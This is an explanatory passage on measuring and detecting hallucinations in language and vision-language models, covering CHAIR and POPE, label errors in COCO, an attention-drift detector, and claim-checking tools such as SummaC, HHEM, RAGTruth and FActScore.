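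The study tested ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on three datasets: open questions with no definitive answer, reading-comprehension questions that the passage does not answer, and multi-step questions with a necessary document removed. On average, the margin told answerable from unanswerable questions with an AUROC of 0.81, so the models detect some difference between the two kinds of question. Yet they leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable ones. Each model's average ranged from 11% for a Qwen model with 9 billion parameters to 41% for a Gemma model with 4 billion.

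Nguyen and colleagues looked for the components responsible by putting an adjustable gate on every attention head and every MLP sublayer, the part of a layer that processes each token's vector separately. They trained the gates to separate answerable from unanswerable questions, once under pressure to open them all and once under pressure to close them. The components whose gates resisted the pressure form the circuit, which contained a median of 5.2% of all components. Those that promote answering tend to act in earlier layers, while those that promote abstaining act later and are often too weak to reverse the lean towards answering that has built up by then.

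In one example, Qwen 3.5 4B still had a margin of +3.25 in favour of answering an unanswerable question after the late components had pushed towards abstaining. Amplifying the abstaining components a thousandfold left unsupported answers largely unchanged, although amplifying the answering components only tenfold almost eliminated unnecessary abstentions. A small classifier that used the activity of the whole circuit to decide whether to answer was right 12.2 percentage points more often than the model's own margin. The gains also appeared in models with 27 to 35 billion parameters.

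Nguyen and colleagues conclude that these models recognize unanswerable questions but fail to act on that knowledge, which fits the idea that post-training could make better use of signals the models already have. The finding may not extend to birthdays a model never learned. The unanswerable questions in the study have no answer at all, or none in the text provided, and their wording may reveal this. A question about an obscure person's birthday is worded just like one about Einstein's, so the wording can't show whether the model knows the answer.

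### Measured rates

Frontier models now do much better on short factual questions than the two small OpenAI models in the table. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a web page on the honesty tests for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model answered 70.2% of questions correctly on SimpleQA Verified, a checked version of SimpleQA, and 70.8% on AA-Omniscience, another test of factual knowledge. These are accuracy rates, not hallucination rates. The model gave wrong answers to at most about 30% of the questions on each test, because it will have declined to answer some of those it didn't get right.

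The same page reports two tests with a different design. ECLeKTic consists of questions about topics that had a Wikipedia article in only one language when its makers collected the data, and the version used here covers 12 languages. Mythos Preview answered 12.1% of these questions incorrectly and chose "Unsure" for 55.2%, which leaves about a third correct. Its error rate was low largely because it abstained so often. In the false-premise test, each question contains a false assumption that the model has to reject. Mythos Preview did so 80.0% of the time, compared with 76.0% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 56.7% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

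The hallucination rates published for AA-Omniscience are also easy to misread. According to the website Live in the Future, GPT-5.5 has an accuracy of 57% and a hallucination rate of 86%. These add up to more than 100%, so they cannot be shares of the same total. Live in the Future divides one by the other and arrives at about 1.5 confident errors for every correct answer, but a model that gets 57% right can get at most 43% wrong, or about 0.75 errors per correct answer. The hallucination rate is more likely the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model did not answer correctly. In that case, GPT-5.5 answered about 37% of all questions wrongly and abstained on about 6%. The site gives hallucination rates of 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7. If these rates are calculated the same way, the two models decline a far larger share of the questions they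 cannot answer than GPT-5.5 does, but the rates are not the probability that a given answer is wrong.

Rates on everyday use are much lower. AIgazine, a news site reporting on OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.2, describes a test with thousands of prompts designed to resemble real ChatGPT conversations. An AI grader with web access checked the answers. For GPT-5.2 Thinking, 0.8% of claims were incorrect, and 5.8% of responses contained at least one major error. Most of such a gap arises because a long response contains many claims. If each claim had an independent 0.8% chance of being wrong, a response with seven or eight claims would contain an error about 6% of the time. The improvement over GPT-5.1 Thinking also depends on whether claims or responses are counted. The rate of incorrect claims fell by 47%, from 1.5%, while the share of responses with a major error fell by 34%, from 8.8%.

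Comparing an 86% rate for one model with 0.8% for another therefore gives almost no evidence about which hallucinates more. The rates have different denominators and come from different questions, since test designers choose difficult factual questions while most users ask about easier things. Access to web search also matters, and OpenAI notes that some models reach close to 100% accuracy on SimpleQA, where o4-mini got 24%. Many tests use a language model as the grader, and according to the OpenAI preprint, these graders sometimes mark a confident bluff as correct.

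Which of two models scores higher on the same questions can depend on what they are told about scoring. On the standard version of SimpleQA, o4-mini is slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini. When Kalai and colleagues told the models how answers would be scored, and that guessing was best if wrong answers carried no penalty, GPT-5-mini became the more accurate. Its lower score had partly reflected a tendency to abstain rather than a lack of knowledge.

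Some tests supply a document and check whether the model's answer is supported by it. These tests measure faithfulness rather than factuality, and Liu and colleagues point out that a model may improve at one while getting worse at the other. A low hallucination rate on a summarization leaderboard is therefore a poor guide to how accurately a model will answer questions from memory.

Comparisons over time have the same weakness, even within one company. The safety test section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that scores from earlier cards are generally not directly comparable because the datasets, graders and policies change. In September 2026, less than three weeks after publishing the card, OpenAI revised Astra's results on HealthBench, a set of health evaluations, because it had misconfigured the original runs.

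## Detecting objects that are not in the image

Photographs are convenient for checking a model's claims because anyone can see whether one shows a dog. For some collections, annotators have already recorded the objects in each photograph, so a program can check the captions. The usual choice is Microsoft's COCO collection, whose annotators recorded 80 kinds of object. The two standard tests built on it are CHAIR, which counts absent objects in captions, and POPE, which asks a model yes-or-no questions. Both are easy to run, but CHAIR favours models that write little, POPE's main score favours models that tend to answer yes, and COCO contains enough mistakes to change which model ranks first.

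### Why a table suggests a chair

A vision-language model combines a language model with a *visual encoder*. *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026) describes a common design in which the encoder cuts the image into small squares, for instance 16 by 16 pixels, and turns each into a vector. Further layers mix information between the vectors, so the vector for a square of brown fur can also reflect the grass around it. The language model takes in the resulting vectors, called *visual tokens*, along with the text tokens. LLaVA-1.5, a small open model that many studies use, has 576 visual tokens in a 24-by-24 grid.

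The kinds of object that models hallucinate suggest that earlier words in a caption can outweigh what the image shows. In the captioning systems that Rohrbach and colleagues tested in 2018, furniture made up 20% to 50% of all hallucinated objects, and almost every system hallucinated dining tables most often. The words "sitting" and "top" often came before a hallucinated table, "kitchen" before a sink, and "laying" before a bed. Objects that were in the image had a similar effect, such as laptops added to captions of cats and chairs to captions of dogs. Hallucinated objects came sixth on average in sentences of nine words, late enough for earlier words to have triggered them. A hallucinated object also affects the words that follow it. When the researchers blocked one system from naming absent objects, the words after that point changed 47.3% of the time.

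Models built on large language models show the same pattern. *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023) found that the ten most common COCO objects made up 42% to 55% of the objects that four such models hallucinated. If the models had hallucinated all 80 kinds of object equally often, the figure would have been 12.5%. In pictures with a dining table, the ten objects that most often appear with one made up 56% to 66% of the hallucinated objects. *Evaluating Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models based on Context-Aware Object Similarities* (Datta and Sundararaman, 2025) found that 20% of the objects LLaVA hallucinated, and 16% of those mPLUG-Owl hallucinated, were the ones that appeared most often in the training data with an object the model had already mentioned.

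These figures are correlations, so they don't prove that language causes the errors. A visual encoder trained on the same photographs could also learn to expect chairs near tables. Rohrbach and colleagues came closer to separating the two causes by comparing each system's errors with the predictions of the words-only and image-only models from the broccoli example. Systems that hallucinated more tended to make the errors that the words-only model favoured. In one system, errors resembled the words-only model's predictions early in training and the image-only model's later, which suggests that the system learned to write fluently before it learned to use the picture.

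### Counting absent objects

CHAIR stands for Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance. Rohrbach and colleagues compute it in four steps:

1. Split the caption into words and turn plurals into singulars.
2. Use a list of synonyms to map words to the 80 COCO categories, so that "player" becomes "person". Words without a category, such as "park", drop out. Two-word names need special treatment, or every hot dog would count as a dog.
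3. List the objects in the image, using both COCO's annotations and the captions that people wrote for the same image.
4. Count every object in the caption that is missing from this list as hallucinated.

Step 3 uses both COCO's object annotations and human-written captions because each has gaps. COCO has a category for dining tables, but people also write "table" for a coffee table, which the annotators did not mark. The captions leave out many objects that the annotations include. Using either source alone raised the measured hallucination rate because correct words counted as errors.

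The results go into two formulas:

CHAIR_i = hallucinated objects ÷ all objects mentioned

CHAIR_s = sentences with at least one hallucinated object ÷ all sentences

In the example captions "A woman throws a frisbee to a dog" and "A cat lies on a bed", only the dog is absent from its picture. The captions name five objects (person, frisbee, dog, cat and bed), so CHAIR_i is 1/5, or 20%. One of the two sentences contains a hallucinated object, so CHAIR_s is 50%.

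Papers define CHAIR_s differently. Rohrbach and colleagues count sentences, as does *Learning to Instruct for Visual Instruction Tuning* (2025). Li and colleagues and *MetaToken* (2024) count whole captions, and *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026) also counts captions but calls the result "sentence-level". The difference didn't matter in 2018, when a caption was a single sentence, but today's models write paragraphs. If a model writes two descriptions of five sentences each and one sentence mentions an absent dog, CHAIR_s is 10% by sentence and 50% by caption.

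Before CHAIR, researchers mainly judged captions by their similarity to human-written ones, using scores such as CIDEr, METEOR and SPICE. These scores penalize wrong words, but a caption with enough right words can still score well. In the example of the woman on the phone, the caption with the imaginary bench had a CIDEr score of 0.87, while a correct caption had 0.54. Across individual captions from three systems, the correlation between these scores and the absence of hallucination was only 0.17 to 0.32.

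Training a system to raise its CIDEr score could make it mention absent objects more often. Such training raised one system's CIDEr score from 107.6 to 117.2, but also raised the share of its captions with an absent object from 8.4% to 13.6%. Dai, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Plausible May Not Be Faithful*, found that this side effect was smaller in better pretrained models and reversed for one large model on COCO. The side effect was larger on pictures with unfamiliar objects, where one model's CHAIR_s rose from 21.2% to 32.1%. Rohrbach and colleagues also asked people to rate captions of 500 images. Adding CHAIR to CIDEr raised its correlation with the ratings from 0.28 to 0.32, so CHAIR helped a little, but the two metrics together still did not account for most of what people liked or disliked about a caption.

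### Why short captions score well

Captions that name fewer objects are less likely to contain an error, just as short chatbot responses are. If each named object has an independent 5% chance of being absent from the image, CHAIR_i is 5% regardless of how many objects a caption names. But 14% of captions that name three objects contain an error, compared with 54% of captions that name fifteen.

Li and colleagues gave models two similar instructions, "Generate a short caption of the image" and "Provide a brief description of the given image". With the second, mPLUG-Owl's captions were almost three times as long, and the share with an absent object rose from 25.4% to 76.8%. Its CHAIR_i doubled from 14.8% to 30.2%, so the extra objects were wrong more often than the earlier ones. The models' ranking also changed, with LLaVA having a lower CHAIR_i than MultiModal-GPT under one instruction and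 a higher one under the other. InstructBLIP did best with both instructions, with absent objects in under 4% of its captions, but those captions were only about eight words long. Woo, Zhou and colleagues later measured a CHAIR_s of 53.6% for InstructBLIP in *Black-Box Visual Prompt Engineering for Mitigating Object Hallucination* (2025).

One fix is to ask every model for a detailed description and set the same generous length limit, often 512 tokens. This makes comparisons fairer, but a terse model can still score best. Rohrbach and colleagues suggested measures that also count important objects the caption misses, which would remove the advantage of short captions. Li and colleagues avoided captions altogether.

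### Asking yes or no

Their test, POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation), asks questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?" The usual version takes 500 COCO images with at least three annotated objects each. Every image gets three questions about objects that are present and three about objects that are absent, or 3,000 questions in all. The absent objects come from one of three procedures:

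- *Random* questions draw on any objects that the image lacks.
- *Popular* questions use the most common objects in the collection that the image lacks.
- *Adversarial* questions use absent objects that most often appear together with the ones in the image, such as a chair when there is a table.

The questions about objects that are in the image are the same in all three versions. *Efficient Contrastive Decoding with Probabilistic Hallucination Detection* (2025) describes a larger edition that adds two more image collections and has 27,000 questions.

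POPE reports accuracy, F1 and the share of answers that are "yes". F1 is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), where precision is the share of "yes" answers that are correct and recall is the share of present objects that the model confirms. A model that always says yes has 50% accuracy, 50% precision and 100% recall, so its F1 is 2 × 0.5 × 1 ÷ 1.5, or 66.7%. Answering by coin toss gives an F1 of about 50%, and always saying no gives zero. F1 on its own can be badly misleading, because these three methods get very different scores even though they all ignore the image and have the same accuracy.

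On the random questions, MultiModal-GPT had an accuracy of 50.03% and an F1 of 66.68%, almost exactly what a model would get by always answering yes. LLaVA said yes to 95% of the questions, yet at least four out of five objects in its own captions were in the image. Unlike CHAIR, POPE therefore seems to measure how readily a model agrees that an object is present when a question suggests it, which a model may do often while inventing few objects in its own descriptions.

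### When the annotators were wrong

Both tests assume that COCO's annotations are correct. Neuhaus and Hein (2025) checked this in *RePOPE* by having two people relabel all 500 POPE images and agree on each answer. Of POPE's "yes" answers, 9.3% were wrong and 13.8% were ambiguous. COCO's annotators had mistaken a scooter for a motorcycle, parsley for broccoli and a kite over someone's shoulder for an umbrella. Of the "no" answers, only 1.7% were wrong and 4.3% were ambiguous. Most of the wrong "no" answers involved objects that were hard to spot, such as people behind glass or a sliver of carrot in coleslaw. Ambiguous cases included whether a teddy bear counts as a bear.

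The corrections changed the ranking of the 17 models in the study. By average F1, InternVL2.5-26B fell from first place to tenth, while InternVL2.5-78B rose from twelfth to second. The 26B model had answered "yes" to 54% of the original questions, compared with 44% for the 78B model. About one in eleven of the original "yes" labels was wrong, so models had received credit for some incorrect "yes" answers, such as agreeing that a scooter was a motorcycle. Only 1.3 percentage points separated the top ten models in the original ranking, so even small changes in score could reorder them.

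For most models, the corrections nearly doubled the count of absent objects wrongly confirmed on the random questions. Half of these errors had previously counted as correct answers. Neuhaus and Hein conclude that the random version can hardly measure hallucination any more. They add that correcting the labels doesn't make the test harder. They recommend adding tests with more difficult absent objects, because many models get over 90% right on both kinds of question.

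*Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) reports that most label errors in object detection datasets are objects that nobody annotated. This is compatible with the low error rate for POPE's "no" questions because the two rates have different denominators. An image with three annotated categories has 77 others that it supposedly lacks. If 0.3% of those are actually present, as Neuhaus and Hein found for random questions, about one image in four has a missed category. This estimate is rough because the 0.3% comes from only four or five questions. Missed objects matter more for CHAIR, because a model that correctly mentions one gets a penalty for hallucinating.

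Label errors also distort evaluations of detectors. *SpecLook* (2026) decides when a vision-language model needs to look at an image more closely. After a single view, it accepted 234 answers on POPE that the original labels marked as wrong. Under the corrected labels, 137 of these were right and 41 concerned ambiguous objects, leaving 56 real errors. With the answers unchanged, the corrected labels raised the AUROC of the method's reliability score from 0.805 to 0.896 for one of the two models tested.

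### Cautious models and agreeable ones

Woo and colleagues ran both tests on two open models and two commercial ones. The POPE figures in the table are for adversarial questions. The column for absent objects is calculated from the published accuracy and recall, which works because half of the questions are about objects that are supposed to be absent.

| Model | F1 | Present objects confirmed | Absent objects confirmed | CHAIR_i | CHAIR_s |
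|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 81.7% | 90.7% | 31.2% | 18.1% | 62.8% |
| InstructBLIP | 81.9% | 87.1% | 25.6% | 14.7% | 53.6% |
| GPT-4o | 84.1% | 76.5% | 5.5% | 8.0% | 44.9% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 72.8% | 61.2% | 6.9% | 12.1% | 38.5% |
| Always "yes" | 66.7% | 100% | 100% | – | – |

Claude 3 Sonnet has the lowest F1 of the four models, only a little higher than always answering yes would get. But it confirmed only 6.9% of the absent objects, compared with 31.2% for LLaVA-1.5, so it is much safer for someone worried about hallucination. Its F1 is low because it failed to confirm many objects that were present. Woo and colleagues attribute this caution to company policies against false positives, though this is a guess.

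Some of the "no" answers that make GPT-4o look cautious may be correct. GPT-4o confirmed 76.5% of the objects that POPE lists as present, and Neuhaus and Hein could verify 76.9% of those labels. The two figures could be close by coincidence, because nobody has shown that GPT-4o answered "no" to the questions whose labels failed the check. Still, an accurate model would have to disagree with POPE on some of those questions.

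The CHAIR columns also rank GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet differently. GPT-4o hallucinated a smaller share of the objects it mentioned but had errors in more of its descriptions, as would be expected if it wrote longer ones.

Woo and colleagues also drew circles, arrows and boxes on the images, or blurred parts of them, to see whether this reduced hallucination. When a program chose the marking for each image, GPT-4o's CHAIR_s fell from 44.9% to 32.0%. Choosing the best marking for each image after seeing the results would have lowered it to 8.4%. Part of that larger drop is luck, since the best of several attempts will usually beat a single one, but many hallucinated objects do disappear when the same picture is presented slightly differently.

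All four models date from 2023 or 2024, so the table is better evidence about the two tests than about the newest systems.

### Beyond eighty objects

CHAIR ignores any object outside its list of categories, so a model could mention a nonexistent lighthouse in every caption without affecting its score. Dai and colleagues extended the list to 139 categories for another image collection, which helps, but someone still has to draw up the list.

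Datta and Sundararaman replaced the list with a language model that picks out the objects in a caption. They checked 100 of LLaVA's captions by hand to see what the rule-based method missed. It had found only 59% of the objects, though everything it found was correct. Adding the language model raised the share of objects found to 100%, and 97% of what the combined method found was an object. The few mistakes were words like "night" in "night scene".

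Finding the words that name objects is easier than checking whether those objects are in the image, because there are no annotations to show whether it contains a lighthouse, for example. Datta and Sundararaman use a group of other vision-language models for this check. Those models may share the tested model's tendencies. If they all associate rocky coasts with lighthouses, they could confirm a lighthouse that isn't there, so the method needs to be checked against human judgments before its scores can replace CHAIR's.

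Their method also compares each hallucinated object's word vector with those of the objects in the image, the objects mentioned earlier in the caption and the most common objects in the training data. If a caption mentions a frisbee and then a hallucinated dog, the dog would probably score high on similarity to the caption. These scores can suggest a cause but not establish it, because they measure associations between words and an object may resemble all three groups at once.

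*Negative Object Presence Evaluation (NOPE) to Measure Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (Lovenia, Dai and colleagues, 2023) uses open questions whose correct answer is a negative such as "none" or "nobody". In its example, a model names a man on a bench where nobody is sitting. A language model wrote about 29,500 such questions from image captions, and people judged about 92% of a sample to be valid. All ten vision-language models in the study got less than 10% of the negative questions right. These scores, which look worse than the POPE results, reflect the models' training data as well as poor vision. Only 0.4% of the answers in existing question-answering datasets were negative, so models trained on such data had learned to expect an object as the answer.

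A caption can also describe an object wrongly when the object is present. If a picture shows one white dog under a table, a caption about three brown dogs on the table gets a perfect CHAIR score. According to *Generate, but Verify* (2025), MME-Hall tests number, position and colour as well as existence. *H-POPE* (2024) extends POPE's questions from objects to their attributes. These tests cover more kinds of error but need more detailed annotations, and the teddy bear example shows that people can disagree even about whether an object is there.

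### Following attention through the layers

CHAIR and POPE require annotated pictures, so they cannot be used to warn a user about hallucinated objects in a new photograph. *Detecting Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Cross-Modal Attention Drifts* (Wen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that needs only the picture and access to the model's internal computations. It uses the self-attention weights on each visual token when the model predicts a word. "Drift" refers to the change in these weights from layer to layer.

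When the model is about to write "dog", the detector averages the weights over all attention heads in each layer and scales them to sum to 1. The result shows how the layer distributes its attention over the image. The detector then compares each layer's distribution p with the previous layer's distribution q using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

K = Σ p(x) × ln(p(x) ÷ q(x))

where the sum runs over all visual tokens x. If attention stays where it was, K is zero. Suppose an image had only two visual tokens and attention moved from an even split to 90% on one of them. K would be 0.9 × ln 1.8 + 0.1 × ln 0.2, or about 0.37. LLaVA-1.5 has 32 layers, so each word gets a profile of 31 such numbers. In one of the models tested, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, hallucinated objects showed larger changes on average than real ones in the middle layers, roughly 8 to 16.

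The detector also tests whether the word depends on the picture. It takes the attention map from the layer just before the largest change and paints over the 30% of the image that received the most attention there. It then runs the model again and compares the probability of "dog" before and after. Covering a real dog should make the word much less likely, but the probability should change little if the word came mainly from the frisbee in the sentence. A small neural network combines the profile, the two probabilities, and their difference into a single score.

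To train this network, Wen and colleagues had each of three open models caption 5,000 COCO images and used CHAIR to label the objects as real or hallucinated. The detector therefore needs annotations for training but not in use, and its training labels are limited to CHAIR's 80 categories and include COCO's mistakes. On held-out images, its AUROC for captions was 0.874 for LLaVA-1.5, 0.826 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 0.871 for InternVL-2.5-4B, compared with 0.818, 0.742 and 0.825 for the best competing method. Accuracy is less informative here. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, all seven methods scored between 86.6% and 87.6%, probably because most objects are real and a detector that labelled every object as real would do about as well.

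Most of the performance comes from the attention profile. For LLaVA-1.5, the profile alone had an AUROC of 0.857, while covering the image had 0.728 alone and added less than two points to the combination. For InternVL-2.5-4B, covering the image was close to guessing, at 0.578. It is therefore doubtful that running the model a second time with the image covered is worth the extra computation. The explanation that hallucination shows up as one abrupt shift of attention also looks too simple, because a detector that used only the largest change had an AUROC of 0.727, compared with 0.880 for the full profile in the same experiment.

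The advantage nearly disappears on POPE's yes-or-no questions. A measure of the model's uncertainty about its next token, which needs no attention weights, did almost as well for LLaVA-1.5 (0.811 against 0.814) and better for InternVL-2.5-4B (0.832 against 0.811). The detector's performance also depends on its training data. For LLaVA-1.5, it scored 0.814 on POPE when trained on POPE, but 0.748 when trained on questions about Pascal VOC, another image collection.

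Wen and colleagues also used AMBER, a benchmark of 1,004 images that covers attributes and relations as well as objects. With Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the AUROC was 0.871 for objects, 0.808 for attributes and 0.731 for relations. When they trained the detector on POPE instead, the AUROC for relations dropped to 0.664. These models all have only 4 to 7 billion parameters. Developers of commercial models do not usually give users attention weights, so outsiders could not run this detector on GPT-4o.

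## Checking claims against a document or outside evidence

Anyone can check a written claim without access to the model that produced it, provided there is something to check it against. For a summary, that is the original document. For an open question, a checker has to find its own evidence, usually in Wikipedia or through a web search. Both kinds of check follow the same steps:

1. Split the text into atomic claims.
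2. Find the evidence that bears on each claim.
3. Judge whether the evidence supports the claim.
4. Combine the verdicts into a score for the whole text.

Each step can go wrong. The split can drop a word that changes the meaning of a claim, or turn one fact into four. The search can miss the page that would confirm or refute the claim, or find a page that is itself wrong. The judge can misread good evidence. In the last step, averaging the results can hide one important false claim among many correct ones.

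### Splitting a text into claims

The best-known checkers for open questions, FActScore and SAFE, use a language model to split text into claims. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, found several faults in these claims. FActScore leaves pronouns in place, so one claim from a biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty was "His notable film credits include The Game", which can't be checked without knowing who "his" refers to. SAFE adds a step that rewrites such claims, but like FActScore it extracts everything in the text, including "My grandpa assembled a TV" and "3.2 is a number". It also produces overlapping claims. From one statement about Longwood House, it extracted that the house is a place, that it is a Napoleonic museum, that it is one of the best such museums, and that it is one of the best in the world. If only the last claim is false, the statement still scores three out of four.

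Song and colleagues' own method, VeriScore, extracts only verifiable claims. Each describes a single event or state, with the details of time and place needed to identify it. The extraction model processes one sentence at a time, with up to three sentences before it and one after as context, so it can replace "he" with a name. Three annotators compared the two methods' claims on a range of texts and preferred VeriScore's in 334 of 360 judgments. The number of verifiable claims per sentence also varied sensibly with the kind of text, from 0.03 in short stories to 2.31 in continuations of recent non-fiction books.

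Longer claims get no partial credit, however. VeriScore treats "Jensen Huang founded NVIDIA in 1993 in California" as one claim, so the whole claim would fail if the year were wrong. A method that splits it into three claims would still count two as correct. Scores from checkers that split text differently are therefore not comparable, even for the same text and evidence.

### Comparing a summary with its document

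An *entailment classifier* is a model, usually a small one, that takes two texts, a premise and a hypothesis, and outputs the probabilities that the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or is neutral about it. Its training data are mostly single sentences that people have paired and labelled.

Entailment classifiers check summaries poorly when they take the whole document as the premise and the whole summary as the hypothesis. Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021), in *SummaC*, cite an earlier test in which such classifiers were right only 52% of the time. They attribute this to the classifiers being trained on sentences but tested on documents. In one of their examples, the document doesn't support the last of three summary sentences, yet a classifier that took both texts whole gave a probability of 0.91 that the document entails the summary.

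SummaC instead compares every document sentence with every summary sentence and keeps the highest entailment probability for each summary sentence. In the example, these values are 0.98, 0.99 and 0.04, so the unsupported sentence stands out. SummaC averages them to give the summary a score of 0.67.

Suppose a document about a company's results contains three sentences:

- The company had forecast revenue of $520 million for the quarter.
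- Revenue came to $498 million, up 6% from a year earlier.
- Deliveries to two large customers were late.

A model summarizes it as "Revenue rose 6% to $498 million, exceeding the company's forecast. Some deliveries were late." The company missed its forecast by $22 million, so the summary turns a disappointing result into a good one. Applying SummaC's procedure to the four atomic claims in the summary, with made-up but plausible probabilities, gives this:

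| Document sentence | Revenue rose 6% | Revenue was $498 million | Revenue exceeded the forecast | Some deliveries were late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast of $520 million | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| Revenue of $498 million, up 6% | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Late deliveries | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.97 |
| Highest value | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.97 |

The average of the highest values is 0.76, so a checker that accepts anything above 0.5 will accept the summary. A checker that used the lowest value, 0.10, would reject it. But then a single mistake by the classifier is enough to reject a sound summary, and the classifier is more likely to make one on a long summary.

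The example also shows a weakness of comparing sentences in pairs. Only the document's first two sentences together show that the company missed its forecast, so the correct claim "Revenue fell short of the forecast" would probably get low scores as well. Longer passages would give the classifier both figures at once, but they also bring back some of the problems with using whole documents.

Laban and colleagues built a second version that uses all the scores for each summary sentence instead of only the highest. It sorts the scores into 50 bins and learns how much weight to give each bin. Across six collections of labelled summaries, this version reached a *balanced accuracy* of 74.4%, 5 points higher than earlier methods. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of hallucinated texts that a checker flags and the share of sound texts that it accepts, so guessing gets 50% however rare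 hallucinations are.

### HHEM and its single score

Vectara, a company that sells retrieval systems, trained an entailment-style classifier, the Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model (HHEM), specifically to find hallucinations. The open version, HHEM-2.1-Open, has only 110 million parameters. Its training data include RAGTruth, a large collection of labelled answers, but Vectara keeps the details confidential, according to *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025).

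HHEM takes a source text and a generated text and outputs a score from 0 to 1. Vectara's *hallucination detection commercial vs open source a deep dive* treats a generated text that scores 0.5 or less as a hallucination. Vectara's documentation page, *Hallucination evaluation*, interprets the score as the probability that a summary contains no hallucinations, even minor ones. A summary with 19 correct claims and one false one should therefore score close to 0, not 0.95, which is the share of its claims that are correct.

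In the model card for its hallucination evaluation model (HHEM), Vectara suggests testing the model with the source "The capital of France is Berlin" and the output "The capital of France is Paris". Vectara calls this case factual but hallucinated. HHEM measures faithfulness to the source, so it should reject the output even though it is true.

A single score for a long text can miss an error in one part of it. In *Hallucination Detection and Evaluation of Large Language Model*, Zhang, Wang and Meng (2025) ran HHEM on HaluEval, a collection of sound and hallucinated outputs. HHEM caught 67.2% of the hallucinated short answers but only 32.2% of the hallucinated summaries. The researchers explain that most sentences in a summary are correct, which keeps the overall score high. Combining HHEM with a slower method that looks up evidence for smaller segments raised the share of hallucinated summaries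 caught to 54.4%. However, the share of sound summaries accepted fell from 79.4% to 69.0%, and the lookups took about eight hours, compared with ten minutes for HHEM alone.

### Labelling spans in RAGTruth

Some detectors mark the unsupported words in an answer, which shows a reader what to distrust more precisely than a verdict on the whole answer. *RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) provides data to train and test such detectors: 17,790 responses in which people marked any unsupported words. The responses come from retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a model is given documents or data to work from.

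The collection has three tasks. In question answering, the models answered everyday questions from three retrieved passages. In data-to-text writing, they wrote overviews of restaurants and nightlife venues from Yelp's structured data and customer reviews. The third task was news summarization. Each of the 2,965 inputs has one response from each of six models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Mistral 7B and three sizes of Llama 2.

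Annotators assigned each unsupported span to one of four types:

- An *evident conflict* directly contradicts the source, as with a wrong number or name. The false claim about the revenue forecast would belong here.
- A *subtle conflict* changes the meaning of the source, for instance by replacing a term with a stronger one.
- *Evident baseless information* is an invented detail that the source does not mention.
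- *Subtle baseless information* is an inference or sentiment that goes beyond the source.

In one evident conflict, the source passage recommends 3D ultrasound scans between 20 and 32 weeks of pregnancy and adds that the best pictures are between 24 and 30 weeks. The response puts the best pictures between 20 and 32 weeks. Both numbers in the response are in the source, so a check that only looks for matching numbers would miss the error.

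Two annotators labelled every response independently, and a third person reviewed cases where they differed considerably. The two agreed on 91.8% of responses but only 78.8% of spans, so people find it easier to agree on whether an answer contains a hallucination than on where it begins and ends. The annotators may also have missed some errors. *LettuceDetect* (Kovács and Recski, 2025) reproduces an annotated response about quartiles. The annotation shown there marks the phrase "highest 75%", where the source has the lowest 75%, but does not mark the response's incorrect description of the median as the middle value of the lower half of the data.

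Annotators found hallucinations in 43.1% of all responses and in 68.6% of the business overviews. Many fields in the Yelp data are empty, and some models treated an empty field as "no", for example by reporting that a restaurant with no Wi-Fi entry has no Wi-Fi. Niu and colleagues count this as a hallucination but give it a separate tag. They also count claims that the source does not mention but that may be true, such as a restaurant accepting credit cards, and give these a second tag. A researcher who counts only false content can use that tag to find and reconsider these claims.

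Many studies reduce the spans to one label per response. *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) labels a response as hallucinated if it has at least one marked span of any type. On the question-answering part, this gives hallucination rates from 4.4% for GPT-4 to 51.2% for the smallest Llama 2. Under this rule, a response with one debatable inference counts the same as one with five invented facts. *LUMINA* (2025) describes the usual split of 15,090 responses for training and 2,700 for testing. All six models date from 2023, so a detector trained on their errors may have seen few of the kinds of errors that current models make.

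### Finding the unsupported words

Kovács and Recski's LettuceDetect is a small hallucination detector trained on RAGTruth. It takes the documents, question and answer as a single sequence and outputs, for each answer token, the probability that the token is hallucinated. It then merges neighbouring tokens with probabilities above 0.5 into a span. During training, each answer token has the label 0 (supported) or 1 (hallucinated), while the document and question tokens serve only as context.

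The larger version has 396 million parameters and can check 30 to 60 answers per second on one graphics processor, fast enough to check every answer before a user sees it. On RAGTruth, its F1 is 79.2% for deciding whether a response contains a hallucination but only 58.9% for identifying which words are hallucinated.

vLLM (2025), a project that develops software for running language models, adds an entailment classifier to a detector of this kind in a system called HaluGate. The classifier compares each suspicious span with the source. If the source contradicts the span, HaluGate flags an error, and if the source is neutral, it flags the span as unverifiable. If the source entails the span after all, HaluGate drops the warning. In the revenue example, the detector should mark "exceeding the company's forecast", and the classifier should label it a contradiction. A user could then correct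 the false claim at once and look for further evidence on the unverifiable ones.

### FActScore and the reliability of biographies

Open questions come without a document. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, had three systems write biographies of 183 people and checked the claims against Wikipedia. They chose biographies because these consist mostly of specific, objective statements. For a response y, the score is

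f(y) = number of supported atomic facts ÷ number of all atomic facts

and a model's FActScore is the average of f(y) over all responses in which it did not abstain. The definition assumes that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a fact, that all facts are equally important, and that the source does not contradict itself. The second assumption fails in the revenue example, where the summary would score 75% even though its only false claim is the one an investor would care about most.

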